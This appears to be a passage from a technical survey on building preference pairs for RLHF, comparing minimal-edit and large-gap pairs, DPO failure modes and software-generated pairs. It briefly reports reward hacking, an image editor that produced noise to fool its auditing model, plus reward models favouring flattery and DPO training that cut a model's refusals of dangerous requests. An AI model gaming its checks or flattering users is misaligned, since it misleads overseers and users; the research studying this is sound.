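Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether training can change how people compare clips for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Participants watched clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained a point for each coin and earned 50 for reaching its destination. People could judge a clip by the points scored in it or by how good the vehicle's decisions were. These could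 favour different clips, since a detour for a coin might score more points within a short clip but take the vehicle further from its destination.

The researchers tried to steer people towards one rule or the other in three ways:

- **Displaying the numbers.** When the screen showed each clip's score under one of the rules, people's choices moved towards that rule. This isn't possible in ordinary preference learning, where the software doesn't yet know the scores.
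- **Training.** The team taught people to calculate one of the measures, then gave them practice with feedback. With ten people in each group, both rules had a clear effect on later choices.
- **Changing the question.** Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices towards the points rule. Asking which reflected "better decision-making" had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. There were nine people in each group.

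Training carried over only partly to a new task. People learned a rule with the vehicle and then judged a spaceship game that awarded points differently. Those who had learned the points rule still followed it more closely than an untrained group did, but those who had learned to judge decisions followed their rule no more closely than the untrained group. The researchers suspect that calculating the quality of decisions and then learning a new game tired people out. The untrained group also followed the decision rule fairly closely already, which left less room for improvement.

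Changing the question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the team wrote a question meant to make people consider where the vehicle was likely to end up. The question moved their choices significantly towards the decision-quality rule instead.

These results make it plausible that training could bring builders A and B closer to agreement, but the experiments did not test this. Participants learned which quantity to compare, whereas the builders already agree on that and differ over how much is too much. Participants could also work out the right answer from the points, but someone judging softness by eye has no such scale. A limit learned for one attribute, such as how much softer a step may be, may also not carry over to another, such as how much longer it may be.

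Agreement also doesn't guarantee useful labels. In the experiment where people learned and judged the same game, training them in the points rule made their answers more consistent with it. But reward models fitted to those answers performed worse than models fitted to answers from an untrained group. The team attributes this to a problem with recovering rewards from comparisons of points.

For minimal pairs, training might teach every builder to stop at an increase of 0.10 when most owners would prefer steps of 0.15. The labels would then agree almost perfectly, but owners would have to ask for softer steps more often than necessary. A team could reduce this risk by letting a sample of owners choose the step size before training its builders to use it.

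## Whether small or large differences make better training pairs

Minimal pairs take time to find or make, so it matters whether they train better models than ordinary pairs do. Research on language models appears divided. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) notes that some methods aim for the widest possible gap in quality between two responses, while others favour minimal differences. The experiments described here used text and speech, so their results may not carry over to robots.

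### The case for changing as little as possible

As with clips, a preference between two replies doesn't show which of their differences decided it. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues argue that pairs with fewer irrelevant differences give a clearer signal. They contrast such pairs with an existing dataset that simply puts together two replies to the same Reddit post.

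The CLAIR method (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions) starts with a reply from the model to be trained, here Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A stronger model, GPT-4-turbo, then revises the reply to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging. Its instructions are to improve the reply minimally and copy every part that needs no correction. The revision becomes the preferred reply and the original the rejected one.

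The team compared CLAIR with three other ways of making pairs, using the same 32,000 prompts. They tested the trained models on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The original model scored about 41 per cent. The table shows the largest gain from each kind of pair, in percentage points, on two versions of the test. "Words in common" is the number of distinct words or pieces of words that appear in both replies, divided by the number that appear in either.

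| Preferred reply | Rejected reply | Words in common | Gain, June version | Gain, August version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo's revision (CLAIR) | Llama's original | 43% | 7.65 | 5.95 |
| The better of two Llama replies | The worse one | 39% | 4.65 | 5.35 |
| The better of two replies from other models | The worse one | 18% | 2.70 | 4.80 |
| A new reply by GPT-4-turbo | Llama's reply | 24% | 2.45 | 5.05 |

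The first and last rows make the most useful comparison because GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred replies in both. The gain of 2.45 in the last row came from training on the preferred replies alone. Every method that also used the rejected replies made the model worse on the June questions. So being written by a stronger model is not the only reason the revisions helped.

The results are less clear-cut than the first column of gains suggests. Each figure comes from the best of 18 saved versions of the model, chosen by their scores on the test itself. Averaged over all 18, CLAIR's gain on the June questions was 2.93 points. More than half of its best gain came from trivia questions, while its score on the MMLU benchmark questions, another large group, fell from 43.7 to 39.0 per cent. On the August questions, CLAIR led pairs of Llama replies by only 0.6 points.

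CLAIR's advantage also depended on how the model was trained. Write r for the change in a reply's probability since training began:

r = β log(probability now / probability at the start)

where β is a constant. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises

−log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

This widens the gap between the replies without specifying whether either should become more likely. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' alternative, anchored preference optimisation (APO), does specify it. One version, APO-zero, minimises

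−σ(r_preferred) + σ(r_rejected)

so the preferred reply becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. This suits CLAIR, because its preferred replies are usually better than anything the model would write. Another version, APO-down, makes both replies less likely but lowers the rejected one more. It suits pairs in which even the preferred reply is worse than the model's usual work.

CLAIR's best result came from training with APO-zero. With DPO, its best gain on the June questions was 0.55 points, compared with 4.00 for pairs of Llama replies. A builder who switched to minimal revisions but kept DPO, the usual training method, might therefore see no benefit.

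CLAIR's pairs were also far from minimal by the standard of earlier sections. Turning the rejected reply into the preferred one took 1,108 single-character changes on average, and the reviser tried to improve three qualities at once. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues say it is unclear how much revision is best, and suggest testing this with several versions of the dataset, each more heavily revised than the last.

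### The case for large differences

Most preference datasets contain one label per pair. A pair that 55 per cent of people would label one way then counts the same in training as a pair that 95 per cent would. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, worked out how far this moves the training loss from what it would be if each label counted in proportion to how many people agreed with it. Their measure of the mismatch is

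[variance of p + (1 − average p)²] × average of d²

where p is the probability that people prefer the favoured reply and d is the gap between the two replies' scores. The part in square brackets is small when nearly everyone would agree about nearly every pair, which is why the team recommends pairs with large and consistent gaps.

This derivation multiplies the two averages, which is correct only if p and d are unrelated, but in the Bradley–Terry model p depends on d. For a single pair, the mismatch is the square of (1 − p)d. The value of (1 − p)d is 0.09 for a gap of 0.2, 0.28 for a gap of 1.3 and 0.07 for a gap of 4. By this calculation, medium gaps cause the largest mismatch, and very close pairs cause little.

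The experiments are more persuasive. Lin and colleagues used HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices between chatbot replies. They fitted a reward model to all the pairs set aside for reward training, used it to measure the gap between the two replies' scores in each pair, and fitted a new reward model to only the pairs with the largest gaps. They then trained language models with the new reward model and had GPT-4 compare their replies with the ones people had preferred in the dataset. The table shows how often the trained models won, and gives the best result where the team tried subsets of several sizes.

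| Model | All pairs | Random subset | Pairs with the largest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% (kept 40% of pairs) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% (kept 60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% (kept 50%) |
| Llama 2 7B, trained by DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% (kept 60%) |

Throwing away around half the data therefore improved every model. With 512 test prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about 3 to 4 percentage points, so the smaller gains are less certain.

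The discarded labels were probably unreliable. When GPT-4 relabelled a sample of pairs 12 times each, its labels matched the original labels 83 per cent of the time for the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, but less than half the time for the fifth with the smallest. Reward models trained only on pairs with the smallest gaps were right less than half the time.

Yet the filtered data made the reward models more confident without making them noticeably better at picking the preferred reply in new pairs. The larger gaps between their scores may have given the language model a stronger training signal, which would explain how it improved without a more accurate reward model.

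*Step-Audio-EditX Technical Report* (Yan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that required even larger differences for a model that changes the emotion or style of recorded speech. To train its reward model, people rated 20 versions of each recording on a five-point scale, and the team kept only pairs whose ratings were more than 3 points apart. If the raters used whole numbers, every pair combined a 5 with a 1. For pairs that a language model had rated from 1 to 10, the team required a gap of more than 8 points.

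The finished model worked well, but Yan and colleagues report no comparison with a version trained on pairs with smaller differences. Their results show that a model can learn from extreme pairs alone, but not that extreme pairs work better.

A filter like this also depends on how the gap is measured. *Less is More* (2025) compares two common measures, one from a separate reward model and one from the changes in probability during preference training. They were only weakly correlated, and some pairs with a large gap on one measure had a large gap in the opposite direction on the other. The paper proposes giving low priority to any pair with a small gap on either measure. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, also found that such measures contradict each other. Their method favours pairs where the reward model gives a larger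 gap than the model being trained has learned so far, since those leave the most to learn.

### How good, how different

These two bodies of work conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues want few irrelevant differences between two replies, while Lin and colleagues want one reply to be clearly better. A single pair can have both properties. Here are four pairs for the owner who wants a quiet robot at night:

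| | Only softness differs | Many attributes differ |
|---|---|---|
| **One walk is much better** | Stomping and tiptoeing, at the same pace and posture | A fast, upright stomp and a slow, stooping tiptoe |
| **The walks are almost equally good** | Two soft walks, one very slightly softer | A soft walk with a limp and a louder walk without one |

Filtering by score gap removes both pairs in the bottom row, although only the one on the right has many other differences. Revising a reply, as CLAIR does, moves a pair from the right-hand column towards the left and can leave a large gap in quality.

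Yan and colleagues designed each example in their supervised training data to present the same words in the same speaker's voice twice, once neutrally and once with a strong emotion or style. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) also describes combining the two approaches. The developers scored several replies to each prompt and paired the best with the worst. For prompts that tested instruction-following, they then used CLAIR to refine the preferred reply.

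Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, tested the two quantities together. They scored each pair by

(σ(reward gap) − 0.5) / (edit distance + probability difference + 1)

The score divides how much better the preferred reply is by how different the two replies are, both in wording and in how likely the untrained model is to write them. A high score therefore means a large improvement for a small overall change.

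Across many training sets, this ratio predicted improvement on AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark, better than any of its parts. Its correlation with improvement was 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap, −0.51 for edit distance and −0.55 for the probability difference. When Huang and Goyal used the ratio to choose new pairs from an existing pool of replies by two other models, a small Llama model's win rate rose from 20.0 to 24.5 per cent.

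Huang and Goyal also tried choosing the most similar replies regardless of quality. Llama 2 won 12.6 per cent of comparisons before training, 22.4 per cent after training on pairs chosen with the full ratio, and only 14.8 per cent after training on the most similar pairs. They explain that choosing by similarity alone removes useful differences along with the irrelevant ones. Leaving edit distance out of the ratio had a smaller effect, raising the win rate to 24.0 per cent but lowering the score on another benchmark.

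In one dataset from the same project, the preferred reply always came from the stronger of two models, which also used more emojis. The model trained on these pairs picked up such irrelevant stylistic habits and did worse on AlpacaEval than before training. Some of the labels were probably also wrong, since a reward model scored the weaker model's reply higher in about 30 per cent of the pairs.

A large gap may also help because it usually requires a very good preferred reply, which has little to do with contrast. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) suggests that the main benefit comes from better preferred replies. Worse rejected replies may add little. If so, a builder could get much of the benefit by improving the preferred reply in each pair.

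None of this shows how large a change RBA-Local needs. Pairing a stomping walk with a tiptoeing one makes clear which direction counts as softer, but using that pair as an anchor and target would train the robot to jump from one extreme to the other. The evidence for holding other attributes fixed therefore applies to RBA-Local more directly than the evidence for large gaps does.

### When training makes the preferred reply less likely

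Very similar replies can cause a further problem for DPO. A language model writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose the preferred reply is "Turn left at the bridge" and the rejected one is "Turn right at the bridge". The first word is equally likely in both, so it cancels out of the comparison. The words "at the bridge" don't cancel, because they follow "left" in one reply and "right" in the other.

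Training can widen the gap by making "at the bridge" less likely after "right". But the network represents "Turn left" and "Turn right" in similar ways, so the phrase may become less likely after "left" too. If "Turn" is certain, the probabilities might change like this:

| | Before, left / right | After, left / right |
|---|---|---|
| The word "left" or "right" | 50% / 50% | 60% / 20% |
| "at the bridge" after that word | 80% / 80% | 50% / 30% |
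| The whole reply | 40% / 40% | 30% / 6% |

The preferred reply is now five times as likely as the rejected one, so DPO's loss has improved. But the model has become less likely to give the preferred reply and more likely to give replies other than these two.

Pal and colleagues (2024), in *Smaug*, linked this failure to pairs with a small edit distance. Their remedy, DPO-Positive, subtracts a penalty from the gap whenever the preferred reply becomes less likely than it was at the start:

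−log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected − λ max(0, −r_preferred))

If λ is 10, the change in the example gives a higher loss than leaving the model unchanged. Developers have adopted the method, for example for the Polish language model described in *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025).

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed that the failure can occur even when each reply is a single token. They trained small language models to prefer "No" to "Never" as the answer to a prompt. In one model, the probability of "No" fell from 85 per cent to as low as 1 per cent during training, while "Yes" became more likely.

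A simplified example shows how this can happen. A language model stores a list of numbers for each token, and the more closely a token's list matches the model's internal state, the more likely that token is. Suppose each list has only two numbers, one for how negative the word is and one for how well it works as a short answer:

| Token | Numbers | Effect of one step of training | Probability before | Probability after |
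|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 1) | +1 | 90% | 71% |
| Never | (2.5, −1) | −3.25 | 5% | 0.1% |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +3 | 5% | 29% |

Training moves the internal state in the direction "No" minus "Never", which is (−0.5, 2). The effect on each token is found by multiplying this direction by the token's numbers and adding the results. Since both words are negative, the difference between them contains almost no negativity and mostly favours short answers. Training therefore favours "Yes" even more than "No".

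Training on pairs of similar replies can make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse dangerous requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. In over 70 per cent of the training pairs, both replies were refusals, so the model was mostly learning to prefer one refusal to another, as it might learn to prefer "No" to "Never".

In a general dataset of chatbot replies, edit distance (roughly, the number of changed words) did not predict how much probability the preferred replies would lose, but a measure of how similarly the model represents the two replies internally did. The test may be weak evidence about pairs that differ by one word, because few separately written replies are that close. Still, it means that a builder can't make a pair safe just by changing more words.

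Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the least similar internal representations prevented the drop in refusals, and worked better than adding a loss term that directly rewards the preferred reply. However, in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a later study of DPO, such a term largely prevented preferred replies from losing probability.

RBA-Local avoids this failure because its reward model only scores clips. The model does not generate them, so training cannot lower its probability of producing the preferred clip.

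### Training on the words that differ

DPO-Positive protects the preferred reply as a whole. More recent methods work on individual tokens, and two 2026 studies tested them on pairs that were intentionally kept similar using software.

In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models to extract structured records from scientific and medical text. They made each rejected answer by slightly altering a correct one, for example by swapping a label for another that the model often confused with it, so the two answers in a pair shared nearly all their tokens. On the main medical labelling task, DPO-Positive scored higher than DPO for all six models, but by less than 0.3 points for five of them. For four of the six, both methods did worse than ordinary training on correct answers.

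The team's method gives extra training to any token in the preferred answer to which the model assigns a low probability. On the same task, it scored an average of 4.5 points higher than ordinary training. These results suggest that the loss of probability is only part of the problem, and that much of DPO's training also goes to brackets, field names and other tokens that don't affect which answer is right.

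*TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) provides the more direct test of whether minimal edits are worthwhile. The team wanted to stop a chatbot for autistic children from going along with a child's mistakes, which a therapist would avoid doing. They had GPT-4.1 turn bad replies into good ones, or the reverse, first with as few changes as possible and then without that instruction. The table shows how often models trained on each set of pairs avoided this fault, as judged by GPT-4.1.

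| Training method | Minimal edits | No such instruction | Difference in test cases (out of 182) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.8% | 84.1% | 5 |
| SimPO | 77.5% | 75.8% | 3 |
| ConfPO | 70.3% | 67.0% | 6 |
| OTPO | 90.1% | 89.0% | 2 |
| TD-DPO (the team's method) | 92.3% | 87.9% | 8 |

Minimal edits helped with all five methods, which is some evidence of a real benefit, but none of the differences is large. Asking for minimal edits also added almost no work, because software did the editing. Collecting minimal pairs of behaviour clips would take more work, given that the *MotionFix* annotators rejected most of the pairs they saw.

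DPO corrected most of the targeted fault but again had side effects. The share of replies with 30 or more tokens rose from 2 to 10 per cent, and the replies became about four times as repetitive. Lai and colleagues found that DPO had disturbed the words that the two replies in a pair shared. They avoided this damage by doubling the weight of words that appear only in the rejected reply and halving the weight of shared words. Reducing the weight of shared words almost to zero worked less well. They think these words help keep the model stable.

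Researchers have not yet agreed on how to choose the weights. *GAW-PO* (2026) criticises methods that treat a word as shared whenever it appears in the other reply, because the same word can serve a different purpose there. It proposes checking whether penalising a word in the rejected reply would also work against the preferred one. For now, a team that pays for minimal pairs in text also has to choose its training method carefully, or the pairs may do some harm.

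### Narrow edits can teach narrow cues

Researchers had already tried minimal edits by hand in text classification. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) asked crowdworkers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while keeping them coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. Classifiers trained only on the original reviews did poorly on the rewritten ones, which suggests that they had relied on words that merely tended to occur in positive or negative reviews. Training on both versions made them much more reliable on both.

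Joshi and He (2022) later found a weakness in this approach. Editors change only some of the features that matter, and a classifier trained on their edits may learn to ignore the rest. If most editors turn a bad review into a good one by replacing "awful" with "wonderful", the classifier may learn to rely on those adjectives and overlook a reviewer who says they walked out halfway through. Minimal edits make this more likely, because an editor who has changed one adjective has no reason to change anything else.

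Lai and colleagues' experiment could not have revealed this problem, because they used the same editing procedure to make their training and test pairs. Lin and colleagues may have run into a similar problem with large gaps. Their models got worse when they kept too few pairs, and they suspect that the remaining examples were so alike that the reward model learned an oversimplified preference.

The equivalent problem would arise for a walking robot if the builder of the pairs always made the steps softer by slowing the feet before they land. Every pair could pass all three tests, and the reward model might still give no reward to a robot that softens its steps by bending its knees. The builder could guard against this by softening the steps in different ways across pairs and by testing the model on soft walks made by someone else.

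## Generating minimal pairs by software and having people check them

Someone who has to soften a walk in dozens of ways may prefer to use software. In several projects, software made the pairs by changing one attribute of an existing example, and people only checked the results. Checkers need to judge whether the change is visible, whether it is small and whether anything else changed. Most projects asked their checkers only some of these questions, and a few used no human checkers.

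### Moving one attribute in an image generator

Yu and Grauman built an early system of this kind for *Semantic Jitter*. At the time, the largest collections of compared images had human labels for less than 0.1 per cent of the possible pairs. The main problem, which more labels would not have solved, was the shortage of real photographs that differ only slightly in one attribute. A researcher can ask volunteers to smile a little more in each photograph, but has no similar way to vary a shoe.

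The team used a generator that drew small images of shoes and faces from two lists of numbers. One list gave the strength of each attribute, and the other covered everything else, such as pose, background and lighting. For each new shoe, the software first picked a plausible combination of attributes. It then changed the strength of one attribute and kept all the other numbers the same:

new strength = old strength ± 2σ

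σ is the standard deviation of that attribute's scores in real photographs. Each shoe therefore came in three versions, with less, the original amount, or more of the attribute.

If the scores follow a bell curve, a shift of two standard deviations takes an average shoe past about 98 per cent of the others. Yu and Grauman still describe the visible differences as slight, so the generator's scale may not have matched what people see. The scale came from a classifier, and a classifier of this kind ordered real shoes correctly by "colourful" only 18 per cent of the time. Guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time, so the classifier mostly reversed the order.

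About 15 per cent of the generated pairs were unusable, because the attribute did not appear to change, the difference was too small to see, or the images looked too unrealistic to judge. Five crowdworkers labelled which image in each pair had more of the attribute, and their labels matched the intended order 78 per cent of the time. Because they judged only the attribute, they could catch changes that were invisible or went the wrong way, but not other changes, such as a shoe that had also changed colour.

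Yu and Grauman then tested whether this checking produced better models. The table shows how often two kinds of model ordered real pairs of shoes correctly, averaged over ten attributes.

| Training pairs | Simpler model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Real pairs only | 85.5% | 87.2% |
| Half real, half generated and checked | 86.4% | 87.7% |
| All the real pairs, plus unchecked generated ones | 85.8% | 88.8% |

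The neural network did better with unchecked pairs on six of the ten attributes. Yu and Grauman think a large model can tolerate some wrong labels in exchange for more examples. But the unchecked set also kept twice as many real pairs as the checked one, so the comparison doesn't show that checking was wasted effort.

Checking made a clearer difference when the team tested the network on generated images whose order people had verified. For "sporty", the network was right 92 per cent of the time after training with checked pairs, 84 per cent after training on real pairs alone, and 74 per cent after training with unchecked pairs. The unchecked pairs therefore reduced accuracy for this attribute.

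### Letting a language model edit the reply

For text, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, took replies that people had rejected and improved only the parts that needed it. The method allows human or AI editors, but in their experiments the language model Claude-2 made the edits. Each edited reply became the preferred one in a new pair, much as in the contrastive revisions described earlier. The team discarded the replies people had originally preferred, so the number of pairs stayed the same as in ordinary training.

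A reward model trained on the edited pairs picked the better reply 85.2 per cent of the time, compared with 58.2 per cent for one trained on the original pairs. A chatbot trained with the new reward model won 51.2 per cent of comparisons with a reference model, up from 46.5 per cent.

Xu and colleagues also tried a reward model that scores each token and averages those scores to rate the reply. If two replies are equally long and their shared tokens get the same rewards, those tokens cancel out of the comparison, and training acts only on the edited parts. This raised the win rate to 51.6 per cent, a gain well within the 1.8-point margin of error. It also cut the final stage of training from four hours to two.

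The team assumed that every edit was an improvement, and nobody checked the edits. Claude also judged the final comparisons, so a chatbot that had learned to write the way Claude edits could do well in them without people liking its replies any better.

### Rewriting a reply twice

A language model that edits one attribute often changes others too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typing errors, whichever attribute they had asked it to change. They wanted to measure how much a reward model cares about an attribute, which means finding the average of

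R(reply with the attribute) − R(the same reply without it)

where R is the reward model's score. Comparing each original reply with its rewrite gives the wrong answer if the rewrite also has fewer typing errors. The team's solution was to have the software rewrite the rewrite, restoring the attribute to its original state, and then to compare the two rewrites. Both have lost their typing errors, so the errors no longer affect the comparison.

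To test this, the researchers picked an attribute that should not affect the score: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to reviews that started with one. The reward model gave −7.6 to a review that began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". GPT-4o dropped the opening words so that the review started with "Great", but it also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o restored "It was", the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect.

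Other unrequested changes can cancel out in the same way. In another review, GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" and then to "My ex-girlfriend". The couple had broken up in both rewrites, so the break-up did not affect the comparison.

An invented example shows what the method requires when the attribute does matter. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for formality and 2 points for correct spelling, and an informal reply full of typing errors scores 3. In the first case, the software always corrects the spelling. In the second, it also adds a helpful detail worth 0.5 points whenever it makes a reply formal, and removes that detail when it makes the reply informal again.

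| | Corrects spelling both ways | Also adds a detail to formal replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original (informal) | 3 | 3 |
| First rewrite (formal) | 6 | 6.5 |
| Second rewrite (informal) | 5 | 5 |
| Estimated effect of formality from one rewrite | 3 | 3.5 |
| Estimated effect from two rewrites | 1 | 1.5 |

The true effect is 1 point. Rewriting twice removes the error due to spelling in both cases but leaves the error due to the extra detail. The method works only if the unrequested changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the attribute. If formality affected the reward model's score only in well-spelled replies, rewriting twice would measure its effect in those replies and not in the original ones.

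The requirement about direction fails for attributes that are linked by definition, such as the length of a reply and the number of points in it. If each point stays the same length, no rewrite can change one without changing the other.

In the vowel experiment, the method worked as intended. As the researchers added more typing errors, the estimate from one rewrite became increasingly negative, while the estimate from two stayed close to zero. Producing both versions of 25,000 reviews cost only about $60. When the team tested widely used reward models, length had a much smaller effect on scores in doubly rewritten pairs than in a simple comparison of long and short replies. Some of the apparent effect of length may therefore come from other differences between the replies.

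For a builder, the two rewrites usually make a better minimal pair than the original and its first rewrite. But this leaves out the original, which is a problem if it was meant to be the anchor. Suppose that software for softening a robot's walk also smooths out small tremors. Processing each clip twice would give two smooth walks that differ in softness, but the real robot would still tremble, so its reward model would have to score changes from a kind of walk that was absent from its training data. The errors also cancel only on average, so an individual pair can still contain an off-target change and may need a human check.

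### Where people and reward models disagree

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used this double rewriting to test whether reward models' scores match people's preferences. They studied five attributes of chatbot replies: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery of the user (sycophancy) and vagueness. For each attribute, GPT-4o wrote a reply to each of 100 questions, rewrote it to have more of the attribute, and then rewrote it again to have less.

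Three people judged each pair of rewrites, and the majority answer counted as the human preference. Crowdworkers judged the pairs for four of the attributes and could answer "tie". The questions about vagueness concerned research on language technology, so three of the researchers judged those pairs.

Reward models preferred the longer reply in 60 per cent of pairs, compared with 34 per cent for people. For jargon, the figures were 48 and 21 per cent. Across all five attributes, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs. They preferred the flattering reply at close to the same rate as people. Chatbots used as judges chose it about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people.

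The people in this study compared the replies for quality and did not check whether the pairs were minimal. In an example the researchers give for length, the short reply lists three benefits of exercise. The long one also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, so it adds advice and jargon too. Someone who prefers it may just like the advice.

The human majorities were also weaker than the reported agreement rates suggest. The researchers count a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so the rate can't fall below 67 per cent for any pair with a majority. For length, the rate was 71.9 per cent, which means all three people agreed on only about 16 per cent of the pairs. If they had all tossed coins, they would have agreed on 25 per cent. Some dissenters may have answered "tie", but a reward model that disagrees with such a majority is still not necessarily wrong.

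Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models. They took pairs from the models' original training data in which neither reply had the attribute, and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected reply. The models learned to keep preferring the reply without it. The table shows the effect in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. The share of unanimous pairs is calculated from the agreement rates and excludes pairs with no majority.

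| Attribute | Unanimous pairs | Change in preference for the attribute | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 57% | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | 32% | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | 16% | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Flattery | 22% | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | 42% | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and the models' scores on a general benchmark hardly changed. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would explain. The reward models had favoured structure and flattery no more than people did, so retraining overcorrected for both. This retraining always penalises the attribute, although people often prefer a list. A team could avoid the problem by first asking people to judge a sample of pairs, then retraining only where the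 models favour an attribute more than people do.

The retraining pairs were not minimal pairs either, because the two replies in each pair already differed in many ways before GPT-4o added jargon to the worse one. These pairs work by making jargon more common among rejected replies, which weakens any tendency to treat it as a sign of quality.

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) also used software for the checking. GPT-4o-mini turned 50,000 pairs of replies into about 945,000 new pairs in which either the length or the content changed, but not both. A classifier then rejected at most about 1 per cent of them. Since 15 per cent of Yu and Grauman's images were unusable, this low rejection rate might mean that the classifier was lenient.

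After retraining, a reward model's accuracy on pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter reply rose from 25 to 49 per cent. That is about chance, so the model no longer favoured longer replies but was still not good at recognising the better one. Even so, a chatbot trained with it wrote replies about half as long as before, and its length-adjusted win rate rose from 19 to 37 per cent.

### Checking in stages

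Awal, Ahmadi and colleagues (2024) describe much stricter checking in *VisMin*. To test AI models that match images with captions, they wanted pairs of images that differ in one object, one attribute of an object, the number of objects or their positions. A language model proposed each change, such as replacing a dog on a couch with a doll, and an image generator made it. Other software then checked the new images by answering questions about them, and rejected 75 per cent.

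People checked the rest in four steps. At least four out of five annotators had to approve a pair at each step before it could go on to the next.

| What the annotators checked | Approved |
|---|---|
| The image looks natural, and the caption makes sense and fits it | 26% |
| The image shows the requested change and no others | 80% |
| The instruction changes only one aspect of the caption | 84% |
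| The new caption makes that change and no others | 95% |

If each percentage applies to the pairs that passed the previous step, about 17 per cent passed all four steps, and about 4 in every 100 generated images passed both the automatic filter and these steps. One in five of the pairs that reached the second step failed it, although they had already passed the automatic filter and looked natural.

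At these rates, each accepted pair takes about 50 individual judgements, because the first step removes most of the bad pairs. The same checks in reverse order would take about 100.

Requiring four votes out of five also rejects some good pairs. If each annotator approves a good pair 90 per cent of the time, the pair has a 92 per cent chance of passing one step but only a 71 per cent chance of passing all four steps. The rule rejects bad pairs much more often. If each annotator approves a bad pair 30 per cent of the time, the pair has only a 3 per cent chance of passing a step.

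Awal and colleagues used this procedure for the 2,084 examples in their test set. No one checked the 64,392 training examples by hand, but training on them still made CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, better at counting. Its score rose from 18 to 72 per cent on the strictest measure of whether it could tell apart images with different numbers of objects, and from 34 to 50 per cent on another team's counting test. Its score on the positions of objects stayed below 2 per cent. A dataset builder with a limited budget could likewise reserve human checks for the test set, where every bad pair distorts the measurement of every model.

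### Rewarding an editor for leaving things alone

Checking would be easier if the software made fewer unwanted changes. When asked to add glasses to a portrait, an ordinary image editor may also subtly alter the hair and skin. In *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an image editor to make fewer such changes.

The editor first produces a group of 16 attempts at the same request. An AI model that can interpret images compares each attempt with the original and lists two kinds of fault: requested changes that are missing, and changes that nobody requested. A language model merges these lists into one checklist for the group, so that two descriptions of the same fault don't count twice. The first model then goes through the checklist for every attempt. The editor gets two rewards:

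reward for following the request = −(number of missing changes)

reward for preserving the rest = −(number of unrequested changes)

The training procedure puts both rewards on a common scale before adding them. When the researchers added the raw counts before scaling them, the average quality score fell from the original editor's 5.21 out of 10 to 4.35. With separate scaling, it rose to 5.88.

Neither reward was enough alone. An editor rewarded only for following requests changed too much and scored 4.09. An editor rewarded only for preserving the image learned to produce meaningless noise rather than return the original, and the auditing model listed no unrequested changes for the noise. Similarly, someone who checked minimal pairs only for off-target changes could approve pairs with no useful change.

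The finished editor altered pixels outside the intended area 8.4 per cent less than the original editor did, so most of the unwanted change remained. The count also weights every fault equally, so a slightly different shadow matters as much as a new background. Nor does the count limit the size of the requested change.

People checked the auditing software rather than every image. Two annotators reviewed 960 attempts in 60 groups. Both agreed that 553 of the 565 faults the software listed were visible in the images, and they found no obvious omissions in 58 of the groups. This saves human time, but it tests the software only on the kinds of images the editor was producing at the time. Chen and colleagues warn that an editor could learn to exploit mistakes in the software that audits it.

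### Changing the robot's surroundings

A robot's behaviour depends partly on where it is, so software can also create comparisons by changing the environment. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) did this for a delivery robot choosing a route and a robot arm carrying coffee across a cluttered table. The software could change a street's surface or move the objects on the table.

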